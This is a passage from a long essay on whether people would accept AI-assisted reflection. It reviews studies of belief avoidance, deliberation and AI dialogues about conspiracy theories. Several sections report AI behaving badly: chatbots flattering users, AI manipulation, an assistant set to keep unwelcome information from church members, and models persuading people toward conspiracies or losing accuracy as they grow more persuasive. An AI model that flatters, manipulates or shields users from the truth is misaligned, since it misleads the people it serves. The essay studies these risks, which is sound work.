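In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The essay rates the models of its time above most philosophy undergraduates but below doctoral students. It also suggests that human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, and that the best AIs then grade their successors. This works only if philosophers can recognize better philosophy than they can produce. One commenter on the essay, which appeared on the site of the research organization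 Forethought, saw no obvious reason to believe that they can.

The essay also discusses a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several AIs to reason in different ways, see which gave the best answers to questions that people can check, and trust those AIs with the questions they can't. The deacon's rule that scripture always takes precedence would presumably do badly, because it gets the age of the Earth wrong. But Bentham's Bulldog admits that the best way to reason about geology might not be the best way to reason about ethics. Careful reflection might also make an AI's beliefs consistent without correcting its mistaken starting points, as with the coherent fanatic, and greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily correct them.

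Some philosophers think their subject is less unusual than this worry suggests. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, Williamson regards philosophy as a science but, like mathematics, not a natural one. If he is right, we have less reason to expect AI to do worse at philosophy than at mathematics, where it has made spectacular progress. In the July 2026 discussion on Daily Nous, Matthew Braham asked whether an AI's solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, would not be worth reading. Mathematicians can check such a proof step by step, but nobody has a comparable way to check an argument that Hannah should stay in her church.

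In the article that started the discussion, Schwitzgebel argued that human experts think differently from language models, and better. He also said that expert authorship is evidence that a view deserves attention, since nobody has time to examine every argument. One commenter doubted that humans think clearly better than the models. Even if Schwitzgebel is right, Hannah has no philosopher to talk to at midnight, so her alternative to the assistant may be thinking alone or asking the pastor.

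*Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing* warns that training an AI in philosophy could also make it better at persuading people of false positions, which are hard to recognize as false.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of good philosophy. He is more worried about whether they will be disposed to do it in ways that people would endorse. Much philosophy consists of extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, and in ethics there may be no single correct way to do this. If there isn't, an AI would have to learn a human way of extending them, and different people might prefer different ways.

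Carlsmith considers manipulation one of the most urgent examples. People can put off some hard questions until better AI can help, but that AI will also be able to manipulate them, perhaps by methods they have never had to judge. When Hannah's assistant mentions that many devout Christians accept an old Earth, it may be comforting her or steering her, and it needs a sound idea of the difference before it replies.

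## Whether people would agree to reflect

Hannah raised her doubt with the assistant herself. An assistant can do little for people who never raise the subject, and Shlegeris expects most people to avoid it when a belief central to their identity is at risk. In everyday matters, most of us try to believe what we would believe if we were better informed. A driver who thinks a bridge is open will take the word of someone who has just found it closed. Shlegeris claims that people stop deferring in this way when the belief is one they have built their lives around. But this would lead them to refuse reflection only if they expected it to change their minds, because someone who expects an inquiry to prove them right has little reason to avoid it.

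### Attitudes to a wiser self

Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill make a similar guess in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will agree about what is good. They imagine you choosing a birthday present for your partner. You strongly suspect that after countless years of earnest ethical thought you would spend the money differently, perhaps because you could no longer justify putting your partner's interests above a stranger's. They doubt that this suspicion would stop you from buying the present.

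Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would respond to the idea of a wiser self in one of three ways. Some would find it confusing or senseless to reflect on what is good, whatever that turns out to be. Others would assume that their views would hardly change, and still others would find their wiser self unpleasantly alien. Someone who expects reflection to confirm their views might gladly agree to it, while someone who expects to become a stranger would refuse. The pastor has reason to refuse because he has heard his AI's forecast.

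The birthday example supports Shlegeris's view more strongly for values than for facts. A husband can buy the present knowing what the money could do elsewhere, because he wants to go on caring about his wife more than about strangers. A creationist who won't look at the evidence from Greenland's ice, by contrast, is protecting a factual claim.

Still, refusing to look can seem reasonable to the person who refuses. The philosopher Saul Kripke described a puzzle about this, which Gilbert Harman published in 1973. If the pastor knows that scripture is literally true, he can infer that any evidence against it is misleading. Nobody wants to be misled, so he seems entitled to avoid the evidence. Harman answered that new evidence can make a person lose knowledge, so the pastor can't use what he knows now to dismiss evidence he finds later.

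The puzzle helps explain why a forecast that his congregation will lose its faith might not weaken the pastor's own. He can take it to mean that the world will deceive them. But if he expected more evidence and clearer thought to change his mind without any deception, he would already have some reason to change it.

People can also agree to reflect only if certain beliefs stay fixed. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to politicians who choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to put it into practice. The deacon who rejects every argument against scripture already thinks this way, and he could honestly tell a pollster that he believes in careful reflection.

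Even a person who agrees to hear the arguments may not think about them for long enough to be convinced. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. An argument that would convince him after a million years of thought might mean nothing to him after an evening, unless he already wanted to defer to his wiser self.

### The honest chatbot

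Some commenters on Shlegeris's essay doubted that anyone could avoid honest AI for long. One thought the leading companies' rules for their models would already prevent an AI from shielding people from the truth. Another thought OpenAI's rules would let a community's leaders have a chatbot keep unwelcome information from members, but said they would be somewhat surprised if companies and governments that could make AI follow such rules failed to write better ones.

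A supporter of that last point gave a fuller argument for optimism. Nobody will sell a chatbot that stops people from ever talking to an honest one, so most people will eventually talk to an honest chatbot, out of curiosity or by chance. If it cares about their well-being and thinks they are in a bad situation, it will persuade them to keep in touch until they have discussed everything, and in time it will talk them out of their beliefs.

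Shlegeris thought that if people could choose between two chatbots and knew that one would make them lose their faith, they would probably pick the other, and he expected someone to sell them that one. He saw no structural difference between an honest chatbot that would change your mind and a dishonest one that tries to get your money. It would be reasonable to have your own AI watch over your conversations with either. Companies could compete by offering models that agree with their users, and he thought a ban might be needed to stop people from buying them.

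Shlegeris's opponent wasn't very confident, and conceded that the outcome depended on how well someone could be isolated from other chatbots before laws or other safeguards intervened. When Shlegeris pointed out that America tolerates homeschooling, his opponent accepted the comparison but still expected such isolation to remain rare.

Shlegeris seems right about the screening. To protect a family from swindlers, an AI has to read the family's conversations and be able to end them. The pastor could tell the same AI to end conversations with honest critics.

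But the thousand-year period favours his opponent. If a member of the congregation has a 1 per cent chance each year of a serious conversation with an honest outside assistant, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one such conversation in a thousand years is above 99.9 per cent. If screening cuts the yearly chance to 1 in 1,000, the figure is 63 per cent, and at 1 in 10,000 it is about 10 per cent. So the two sides could agree about how people think and still disagree about the outcome, because they make different guesses about how often the screening fails.

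But one conversation may not be enough. The member has to want another, and the elders have to allow it. The optimist also assumes a caring chatbot would try to change the person's beliefs. An assistant that cared about Hannah might decide she was better off in her church, with the friends who look after her children, and correct her only about the ice.

Some people already want assistants that share their beliefs. CBN's *Does Artificial Intelligence Reject a Biblical Worldview?* reports on Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and has built a test of how well AI models support human flourishing as Christians understand it. Nick Skytland, a vice president at Gloo, says that mainstream models tend to give generic or secular advice even to people who ask about faith. He thinks Christians should ask whether an AI represents their values. People can want advice that takes their religion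 seriously without wanting protection from evidence, though one product could supply both.

Other believers distrust such products. In *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions* (Christian Daily International, July 2026), Dennis Petri warns Christians against technology tuned to the biases of their own group, whether liberal or conservative. He wants tools that help people find out when they are wrong, and says this used to be called education and was essential to discipleship. Petri therefore has a religious reason to accept the principle that Shlegeris expects devout people to drop. One article doesn't show how common this view is, but a congregation that shared it might choose the honest chatbot for religious reasons.

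People may also choose flattery without recognizing it. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* discusses a study in *Science* which found that chatbots affirmed what users had done 49 per cent more often than humans did. In several experiments, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. The half who were given a sycophantic AI became surer that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. But nobody had told them which kind of AI they were talking to, so the study doesn't show what they would have chosen if they had known, like the buyers Shlegeris imagines.

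### Choosing not to know

Psychologists and economists have studied people who knowingly turn down information. In a 2007 experiment, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang asked students to choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When the students knew that taking $6 would leave another person with $1 instead of $5, 74 per cent took $5. Other students didn't know whether taking $6 would hurt or help the other person, but could find out for free by clicking a button. About 44 per cent didn't click. Among the students who had the button and for whom taking $6 would in fact hurt the other person, only 38 per cent took $5.

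Linh Vu and colleagues combined many experiments of this type in a 2023 meta-analysis, *Ignorance by choice*, which covered 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. On average, 40 per cent of participants avoided information about how their choice would affect someone else. Participants made altruistic choices 15.6 percentage points less often when they could stay ignorant than when the experimenters gave them the information.

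Some of those who didn't look may have been lazy or inattentive. Vu and colleagues tested whether others wanted an excuse by comparing people who chose to find out with people who were told without being given a choice. Those who chose to find out were 7 percentage points more likely to be generous. We would expect this difference if some selfish people had stayed ignorant so they could take the money and still think well of themselves.

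A father in the congregation might likewise avoid finding out how children fare after a sheltered upbringing, because he would then have to act on the answer. The experiments show that a large minority of people will avoid learning even a simple fact, at no charge, when it could oblige them to give something up. But the participants risked giving up only a dollar, which is a much smaller loss than a religion. Larger stakes could make people more anxious to avoid the truth, or make them feel that they have to know it. The 60 per cent who did look count against the claim that nearly everyone prefers ignorance.

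Gerd Gigerenzer and Rocio Garcia-Retamero surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Germany and Spain for *Cassandra's Regret* (2017). Between 85 and 90 per cent would not want to know about bad events in their future, such as when their partner would die. About 40 to 70 per cent would not want to know about pleasant or neutral matters. More people preferred not to know whether there is life after death than wanted to know. A devout person might decline that answer because she already feels sure of it, while an atheist might want to leave room for hope. If a superintelligent adviser offered to answer such questions, fewer people might accept than optimists assume.

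Other researchers have studied whether people avoid opposing opinions, which are closer to what Hannah's church would have to face. In a 2017 study by Jeremy Frimer, Linda Skitka and Matt Motyl, supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage could read statements from the other side for a chance to win $10, or statements from their own side for a chance to win $7. Nearly two thirds chose the smaller prize, and liberals avoided the other side about as much as conservatives did. This counts against the expectation that only religious conservatives would avoid reflection. In a later study by the same researchers, people said they expected the other side's views to be frustrating and tiring, and to damage their relationship with whoever expressed them. People can refuse to listen for these reasons without suspecting that they are wrong.

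The preference for agreeable information is weaker across the wider literature. William Hart and colleagues (2009) combined 91 studies in which people could choose between information that supported their views and information that challenged them. The average preference for supporting information was moderate, at about a third of a standard deviation. It was larger for beliefs that people held with conviction or linked to their values, which fits Shlegeris's claim. But people preferred challenging information when it would help them achieve a goal. A mother who wants her son to become a geologist would have a reason to learn what geologists think the Earth's age is. She might lose that reason in Shlegeris's future, where nobody needs a career.

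Reluctance to listen can also rest on a mistake. Charles Dorison, Julia Minson and Todd Rogers (2019) found that Americans who had voted for Hillary Clinton overestimated how bad they would feel while watching Donald Trump's inaugural address. Democrats and Republicans made the same error about speeches by senators from the other party, partly because they underestimated how much of the speeches they would agree with. Correcting these expectations reduced people's avoidance of opposing views by 24 to 34 per cent. An emotionally perceptive assistant could do something similar for Hannah by telling her beforehand what a conversation about the ice would be like. The pastor fears something other than an unpleasant conversation, and an honest assistant might have to tell him that his prediction was correct.

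### Changing who one is

Reflection may also put people off because it would change them. Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin studied a related reluctance in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008). In four studies, they asked healthy young people which mental abilities they would take a drug to improve. The participants were much less willing to improve traits they saw as more fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than to improve their concentration.

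Moral disapproval explained little of this. Whether people thought an enhancement was morally acceptable strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves. Similarly, someone might approve of ideal reflection and want it to be available to everyone, but still decline it themselves.

People may be more reluctant to change their moral character than anything else about themselves. When Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2014) asked people how much various changes would alter who someone is, changes in moral traits mattered more than changes in memory or perception. Ideal reflection is supposed to improve people's moral character. The pastor might therefore let an assistant sharpen his memory for scripture but refuse its offer to improve his values.

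The drug studies may, however, overstate how many people would refuse to reflect, because a drug changes people without giving them reasons, while people who reflect can follow each step and stop when they like. Many people who would refuse a pill that made them kinder will read a novel or listen to a sermon that might have the same effect.

The wording of the offer also matters. When Riis and colleagues used advertising slogans that presented a drug as enabling people to be who they really were, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones. Religious believers might decline an invitation to become better-informed versions of themselves but accept one to understand their faith more deeply, even if both led to the same conversations. A company could use this finding honestly to encourage reflection, or equally well to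 convert people.

### Asking people directly

A few surveys have asked whether people would accept reflection as a way to settle moral questions. Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022) surveyed about 1,000 workers in the United States for *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*. A substantial fraction said that their view of abortion would not change even if they changed their minds about a fact the researchers considered relevant, such as whether the fetus is conscious. This may not support Shlegeris, because someone who bases her view on a woman's right to control her body, or on the sanctity of all human life, can consistently say that consciousness makes no difference.

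The same people broadly favoured having society decide policy through some form of reflection, such as democracy, debate between well-intentioned experts or thinking for a very long time. On average, participants expected every method to lead to the view they already held. People on both sides of the abortion debate can't all be right about that, so at least some of this approval depends on a false expectation. The expectation also matches one of the attitudes that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, that of people who think reflection wouldn't change their views.

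Hobbhahn and colleagues then made the questions harder, for instance by having people with the opposite moral or political beliefs make the decisions, and support weakened. When participants had to assume that their friends and family would come to the opposite conclusion about abortion, they no longer agreed on average that this method would produce good policy. They also supported the method less when intelligent, benevolent AIs made the decisions instead of people.

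A follow-up survey of 1,000 Americans, also called *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* and published in 2023, asked what instructions a company should give a very wise and powerful AI. The AI was a personal assistant, a government adviser or a robot employee. Some questions asked how the company should design it and others how far the participant would trust it. Taking the results together, participants ranked the instructions roughly as follows:

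| Rank | Instruction to the AI |
|---|---|
| 1 | Consider many possible outcomes and do what you believe is best for society |
| 2 (about equal) | Ask a wide range of people what they prefer |
| 2 (about equal) | Do what you believe your users would do if they had a very long time to think |
| 4 | Follow your users' own values |
| 5 | Do whatever the company wants |

The instruction to follow the users' own values did well except when the AI was advising a government. People seem happy for an assistant to follow its user's values, but less happy when that user is a politician.

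These answers are more encouraging than Shlegeris's prediction, since many participants were open to an AI that acts on what its users would choose after long thought. But participants gave them before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, at a time when few people had had a long conversation with an AI. The descriptions also left out hard cases, such as the assistant telling users that they would leave their church if they thought for a very long time.

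Even a survey that included that detail might not predict what people would do. Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited illness, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of developing it. Before there was a predictive test, most people at risk told researchers they would take one. Once clinics offered it, fewer than a quarter did so in most countries. No treatment could stop the disease, so many saw little use in knowing. The pastor would have more reason to want an answer, because he could still change how he lives and what he teaches, but he would also risk losing more than his peace of mind.

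## How far reflection and dialogue change minds in experiments

No one has put a person through ideal reflection, so no experiment can show where it leads. Researchers have instead given people a few reasons to weigh, a philosophy class, a weekend of debate or a conversation with an AI, then asked whether their views had changed. Almost everyone in these studies had agreed to take part or was enrolled in a class, so the results concern what happens once people start reflecting, and we can learn little from them about people who avoid it.

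### Reasons and counterexamples

In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) asked people to choose between two options in a moral dilemma. Participants then read reasons for the option they had chosen, reasons for the other option, or both, and chose again. People who read only opposing reasons switched more often than people who read only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. Most participants kept their first choice regardless of which reasons they read, and that choice predicted their final choice far better than the reasons did.

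Participants also rated the reasons on their own side more highly, which Stanley and colleagues regard as partly a motivated bias. That may be right, but people who chose an option for a particular reason would rate that reason highly anyway. Writers of moral dilemmas also give both options something in their favour, so many participants had probably thought of the opposing reasons before reading them. The experiments show that a short list of reasons rarely changes people's minds in cases like these, though an argument they hadn't heard before might do more.

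A counterexample can work like such an argument. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) studied the principle that in matters of life and death we should do whatever is necessary to save the most lives, which most people strongly accept. They asked some participants whether it would be appropriate to kill one person and use the organs to save five dying patients, which nearly everyone rejects, while a control group judged other stories. Participants then marked how far they agreed with the principle on a slider without numbers, which made it hard to remember an answer and repeat it later.

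Those who had considered the transplant agreed with the principle about 0.8 standard deviations less than the control group did, and about 0.6 less six hours later. In a second experiment, some people first saw the principle six hours after the story, and they too agreed with it less than a control group did. This result makes it less likely that participants were only trying to look consistent.

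Horne and colleagues think the method works because it sets two of a person's own beliefs in conflict. Someone can dismiss a statistic about the death penalty as biased, but can't so easily dismiss a judgment they made a minute ago. The mother who was reading her daughter's messages revised her rules in the same way. But participants may not have realized at first that "whatever is necessary" could include killing an innocent person. If so, they learned what the principle implied and may never have held the value they seemed to give up. About two thirds of the participants also didn't return for the later session, though their first ratings didn't differ reliably from those of the people who returned.

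People's moral judgments can also change without any argument. Rehren (2020) compared such judgments at different times and found changes that reasons couldn't easily explain. So if someone's views differ after a period of reflection, we can't assume that the reflection caused all of the difference.

### What expertise and a pause did for philosophers

If practice in reflection protected people from irrelevant influences, we would expect philosophers to be less affected by them. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two versions of the runaway trolley problem, one about diverting the trolley and one about either pushing a man into its path or dropping him there through a trapdoor.

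The order made a large difference. When the diversion came first, 24 per cent of participants judged diverting and pushing morally equivalent, compared with 45 per cent when pushing came first. Philosophers were about as susceptible to this effect as other participants, even if they specialized in ethics, claimed expertise on the problem or said they already had a stable opinion about it.

The wording of a choice mattered even more. Participants chose between a safe programme and a gamble for people threatened by a disease or a nuclear accident. In the disease version, the safe programme would save 200 of the 800 people at risk, which is the same as letting 600 die. The table shows how many participants preferred the gamble in the first such scenario they saw.

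| Description of the outcomes | Philosophers who chose the gamble | Other academics who chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| How many people will be saved | 32 per cent | 43 per cent |
| How many people will die | 79 per cent | 83 per cent |

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order and wording of the cases affected them just as much. Velleman's worry about wording, which he raised against Brandt, therefore applies even to people who know about the effect.

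Fifteen seconds is little time to reflect, and the experiment measured quick ratings of single cases. Philosophers' views on general principles were steadier. About 60 per cent accepted that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect, whichever case they had seen first. An earlier study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found that order affected whether philosophers accepted this principle, but they did not find that effect again.

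Asking people to reflect did change their views in one respect. Of those asked, 39 per cent judged the two trolley cases equivalent, compared with 54 per cent of the others, and they judged pushing or dropping the man more harshly. In a study by Ng, Luke and Gawronski, described in PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, people who thought about the reasons for their choices similarly became more sensitive to moral norms. In these experiments, a little reflection seems to have strengthened our horror at the push, which Peter Singer regards as a relic of evolution and might have hoped reflection would weaken.

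### A class on eating meat

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) ran a longer test that measured what people did as well as what they said. They assigned 1,332 university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The meat group read a ten-page argument for vegetarianism, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a film about factory farms.

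A few days later, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. The researchers also had campus food receipts for 495 students. In the meat group, the share of purchases that contained meat fell from 28 to 25 per cent, and from 52 to 45 per cent among purchases of at least $4.99. The share didn't change in the charity group. The researchers estimated that the effect lasted at least several weeks.

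All the teaching assistants who led the discussions on meat were vegetarians, and the film might have caused most of the change. To check this, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, used teachers with various diets and showed the film to only half of the 730 students. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and the film made no detectable difference. Among the 113 students with usable receipts, meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of purchases, while the share stayed constant among 226 students who hadn't taken the classes. With so few receipts, the size of the fall is uncertain.

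The classes involved some social pressure. Students whose teacher had disclosed being a vegetarian ended up more opposed to eating meat than students whose teacher had disclosed eating it, though opinions moved in the same direction in both groups. At the end of each class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, and between 5 and 79 per cent did so, depending on the class. One teacher reported that a student had stood up and announced a pledge, which seemed to encourage others. If a congregation reflected together, it would be just as hard to tell whether people were persuaded by an argument or by the example of whoever spoke first.

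The effect on behaviour may also fade. Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante gave economics students a class of about 55 minutes on how meat affects the climate and health. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of these students' purchases, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year. Even years of moral reflection evidently don't guarantee a change in behaviour, since Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust had previously found that professional ethicists behave no better than other professors on a wide range of measures, from giving to charity to returning library books.

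Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, attribute the change in views after such classes to students trusting their intuitions less, not to greater deliberation. Whether that is progress depends on whether the intuitions deserved trust, and Singer and the defenders of reflective equilibrium disagree about that.

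### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, an event called America in One Room brought 523 American voters, chosen at random to represent the country, to a Dallas hotel for a long weekend to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Participants read balanced briefing papers, talked in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compares their opinions before and after with those of 844 people who did not attend.

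Democrats and Republicans had been extremely divided over 26 of the policy proposals. By Sunday, the two parties' average positions had moved significantly closer on 20 of them. Republicans' support for the most hardline immigration proposals fell by as much as 40 percentage points, as did Democrats' support for the most ambitious redistribution plans. The control group hardly changed.

For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues questioned the same people again in July 2020. They combined each person's answers on the divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

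| Topic | Before the weekend | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |

Most of the change in policy views had disappeared, and what remained seemed to disappear too when participants were compared with the control group. But a year later, participants still differed significantly from the control group in whom they intended to vote for and what they did at the election. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this lasting effect of the weekend to greater engagement with politics.

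The participants moved left on four topics and right on the economy, which only partly supports the view that informed discussion turns everyone into a liberal. The reversal is harder to interpret. Fishkin and colleagues point out that a deliberative poll is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh, and that memories fade once they go back to their usual friends and news. On this view, the Sunday answers are the better guide to what people would think after ideal reflection. But we can't tell from the scores whether participants forgot the arguments or whether some had been swayed by the friendly mood of the weekend and recovered their real opinions at home.

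The reversal matters for Shlegeris's argument whichever explanation is right. A member of the pastor's congregation who spent a weekend like this would also go home afterwards to a community with much stronger views than most people's friends have.

### Eight minutes with a chatbot

The most encouraging results for the optimists come from conversations with AI about conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that believers had simply never seen evidence that addressed their own reasons, whereas many psychologists had thought that such beliefs resist evidence because they meet emotional needs. The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, explain why, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to change their minds in three rounds of written conversation,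 which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. After the conversation, 27 per cent of believers in the treatment group rated their theory below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent in the control group. In the second experiment, belief fell by 12.3 points more in the treatment group. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no significant return to the old belief.

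*Science*, which published the paper, later issued a warning about it. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had put extra rows in the public data. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues posted corrected data in which the main analyses cover 2,044 believers, down from 2,190. The average reduction is still about 20 per cent of the original belief. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The 2024 paper's exact figures may need small corrections, but the effect looks secure.

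Later experiments tested what made the conversations work. An early version of *Just the Facts* (2026) describes eight variations on the conversation, with 1,297 participants. The 2026 paper reports that the effect persisted when the AI disclosed that its goal was to persuade, presented the exchange as a debate, wrote replies half as long, aimed only to inform, or sent one tailored message instead of holding a conversation. Only telling the AI to persuade without factual evidence and arguments greatly reduced the effect.

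This is good news for anyone who hopes people respond to reasons. It also suggests that, for factual beliefs, an assistant's knowledge may matter more than its emotional skill. A perceptive manner might still help someone like Hannah start the conversation.

Fishkin and colleagues report that in deliberative polls, people who only received information hardly changed their opinions. The AI conversations may have had more effect because the AI answered the particular evidence each believer had given, which a briefing paper can't do. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) compares conversation with information more directly. It covers 472 Americans with conspiratorial beliefs about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and 1,042 with such beliefs about the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built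 chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, some participants talked to an AI about their theory, some read a sheet of 15 sourced facts and others discussed cats and dogs with the AI. The conversations about the theory reduced belief more than the alternatives did. One to two months later, the researchers found effects on other conspiracy beliefs in some analyses but not in others.

### Dialogue about policies and values

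Researchers who have had AI systems discuss matters of value with people have usually asked the systems to find agreement rather than win an argument. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on subjects such as immigration and the minimum wage. The AI drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support, the members criticized it, and the AI revised it.

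The experiments involved 5,734 people. When participants compared the AI's statements with those of human mediators, they preferred the AI's 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points, and the researchers found a similar pattern in an online citizens' assembly drawn from a representative sample of the British public. This is some evidence that conversation brings people closer to agreement, whereas the simulated reasoners in models of reflective equilibrium often failed to converge. But the AI's task was to find wording that a group could accept, and it didn't check anyone's facts, so a group could agree on something false.

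In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman (2024) studied which changes in values people regard as improvements. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI should respond in difficult situations, including one in which a Christian girl is considering an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to in making such a choice and wrote a short description of the value behind their answer. Participants then read about someone who had moved from one of these values to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser.

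About 89 per cent of participants thought the map of values was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest, which is striking for such a divisive subject. But participants were judging changes in imaginary people, and the study doesn't show that anyone adopted a value they had rated as wiser. The chatbot also worded the values, and a sympathetic description can make a value easier to accept. Someone who thinks abortion is murder may agree that a girl needs calm and support but disagree completely about what she may do.

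### Beliefs that people live by

Shlegeris's prediction concerns beliefs at the centre of someone's identity. The conspiracy experiments partly support it. The more important a theory was to participants' understanding of the world, the less the conversation changed their belief in it. Even so, evidence seems to have some effect on people who are strongly attached to a belief. Among participants who gave their theory the highest importance, Costello and colleagues estimated an effect of 5.8 points, about a third of the average in their first experiment, though the estimate is very uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4 points).

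Related studies have tested beliefs tied to prejudice or party. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report that tailored conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories about Jews. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues report that such conversations also reduced belief in false claims about stolen elections. These are still claims about facts, though many people believe them for reasons that have little to do with the facts.

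Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a loyalty in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before the 2024 American election, an AI that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is a large effect for political persuasion, but small beside the 12 to 17 points in the conspiracy experiments. This gap and the reversal after the Dallas weekend both fit the idea that people hold on to values more tightly than to facts, but the studies also differ in their scales, participants and arguments. A conspiracy theorist may be meeting good counterevidence for the first time, whereas voters in 2024 had already heard the case against their candidate. A fair comparison would give the same people equally new arguments about a fact and about a value, and none of these researchers did that.

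Experiments provide little evidence about whether reflection changes religious belief. Will Gervais and Ara Norenzayan reported in *Analytic Thinking Promotes Religious Disbelief* (2012) that people who looked at a picture of Rodin's statue *The Thinker* then expressed less belief in God than people who looked at a statue of a discus thrower. Their experiment had 57 participants, and when Clinton Sanchez and colleagues repeated it in 2017 with 941, they found almost no difference. Looking at a statue is a poor substitute for thinking about God, so we can't learn much from either result about what a devout person would believe after careful thought.

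Costello and colleagues found that participants' religiosity didn't consistently affect how much the conversations changed their beliefs. This suggests that believers as a group are no less responsive to evidence about ordinary conspiracy theories. But the AI wasn't arguing against anyone's faith. Hannah might readily accept a chatbot's correction about the Moon landings but react very differently if the subject were her church.

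### A changed mind may be a worse one

All these experiments measure how far people moved, so we need some other way of knowing which view is better before we can call the movement an improvement. In four studies reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), people chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and talked to an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could persuade them in both directions, so a change in someone's ratings doesn't by itself show whether they now know more. (The researchers afterwards told participants about any deception and had the AI correct its false claims.)

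Costello and colleagues could answer that question for their own experiments because factual claims can be checked. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. We can therefore be fairly confident that most people who changed their minds in those conversations ended up closer to the truth. We can be less confident about conversations with an AI designed to be as persuasive as possible.

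In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue with 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues. Special training made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Models persuaded people best when they packed their replies with information, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the information less accurate. In the conversations that the researchers followed up a month later, roughly 40 per cent of the persuasive effect remained.

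Hackenburg's experiments also complicate the earlier explanation of why the conspiracy conversations worked. Giving the models personal details to tailor their arguments made them very little more persuasive, although even models without those details could respond to what each person typed. In both sets of experiments, what looked like evidence persuaded people. Responding to evidence is sensible when the evidence is sound, but it also leaves people open to a machine that can produce false claims faster than they can check them.

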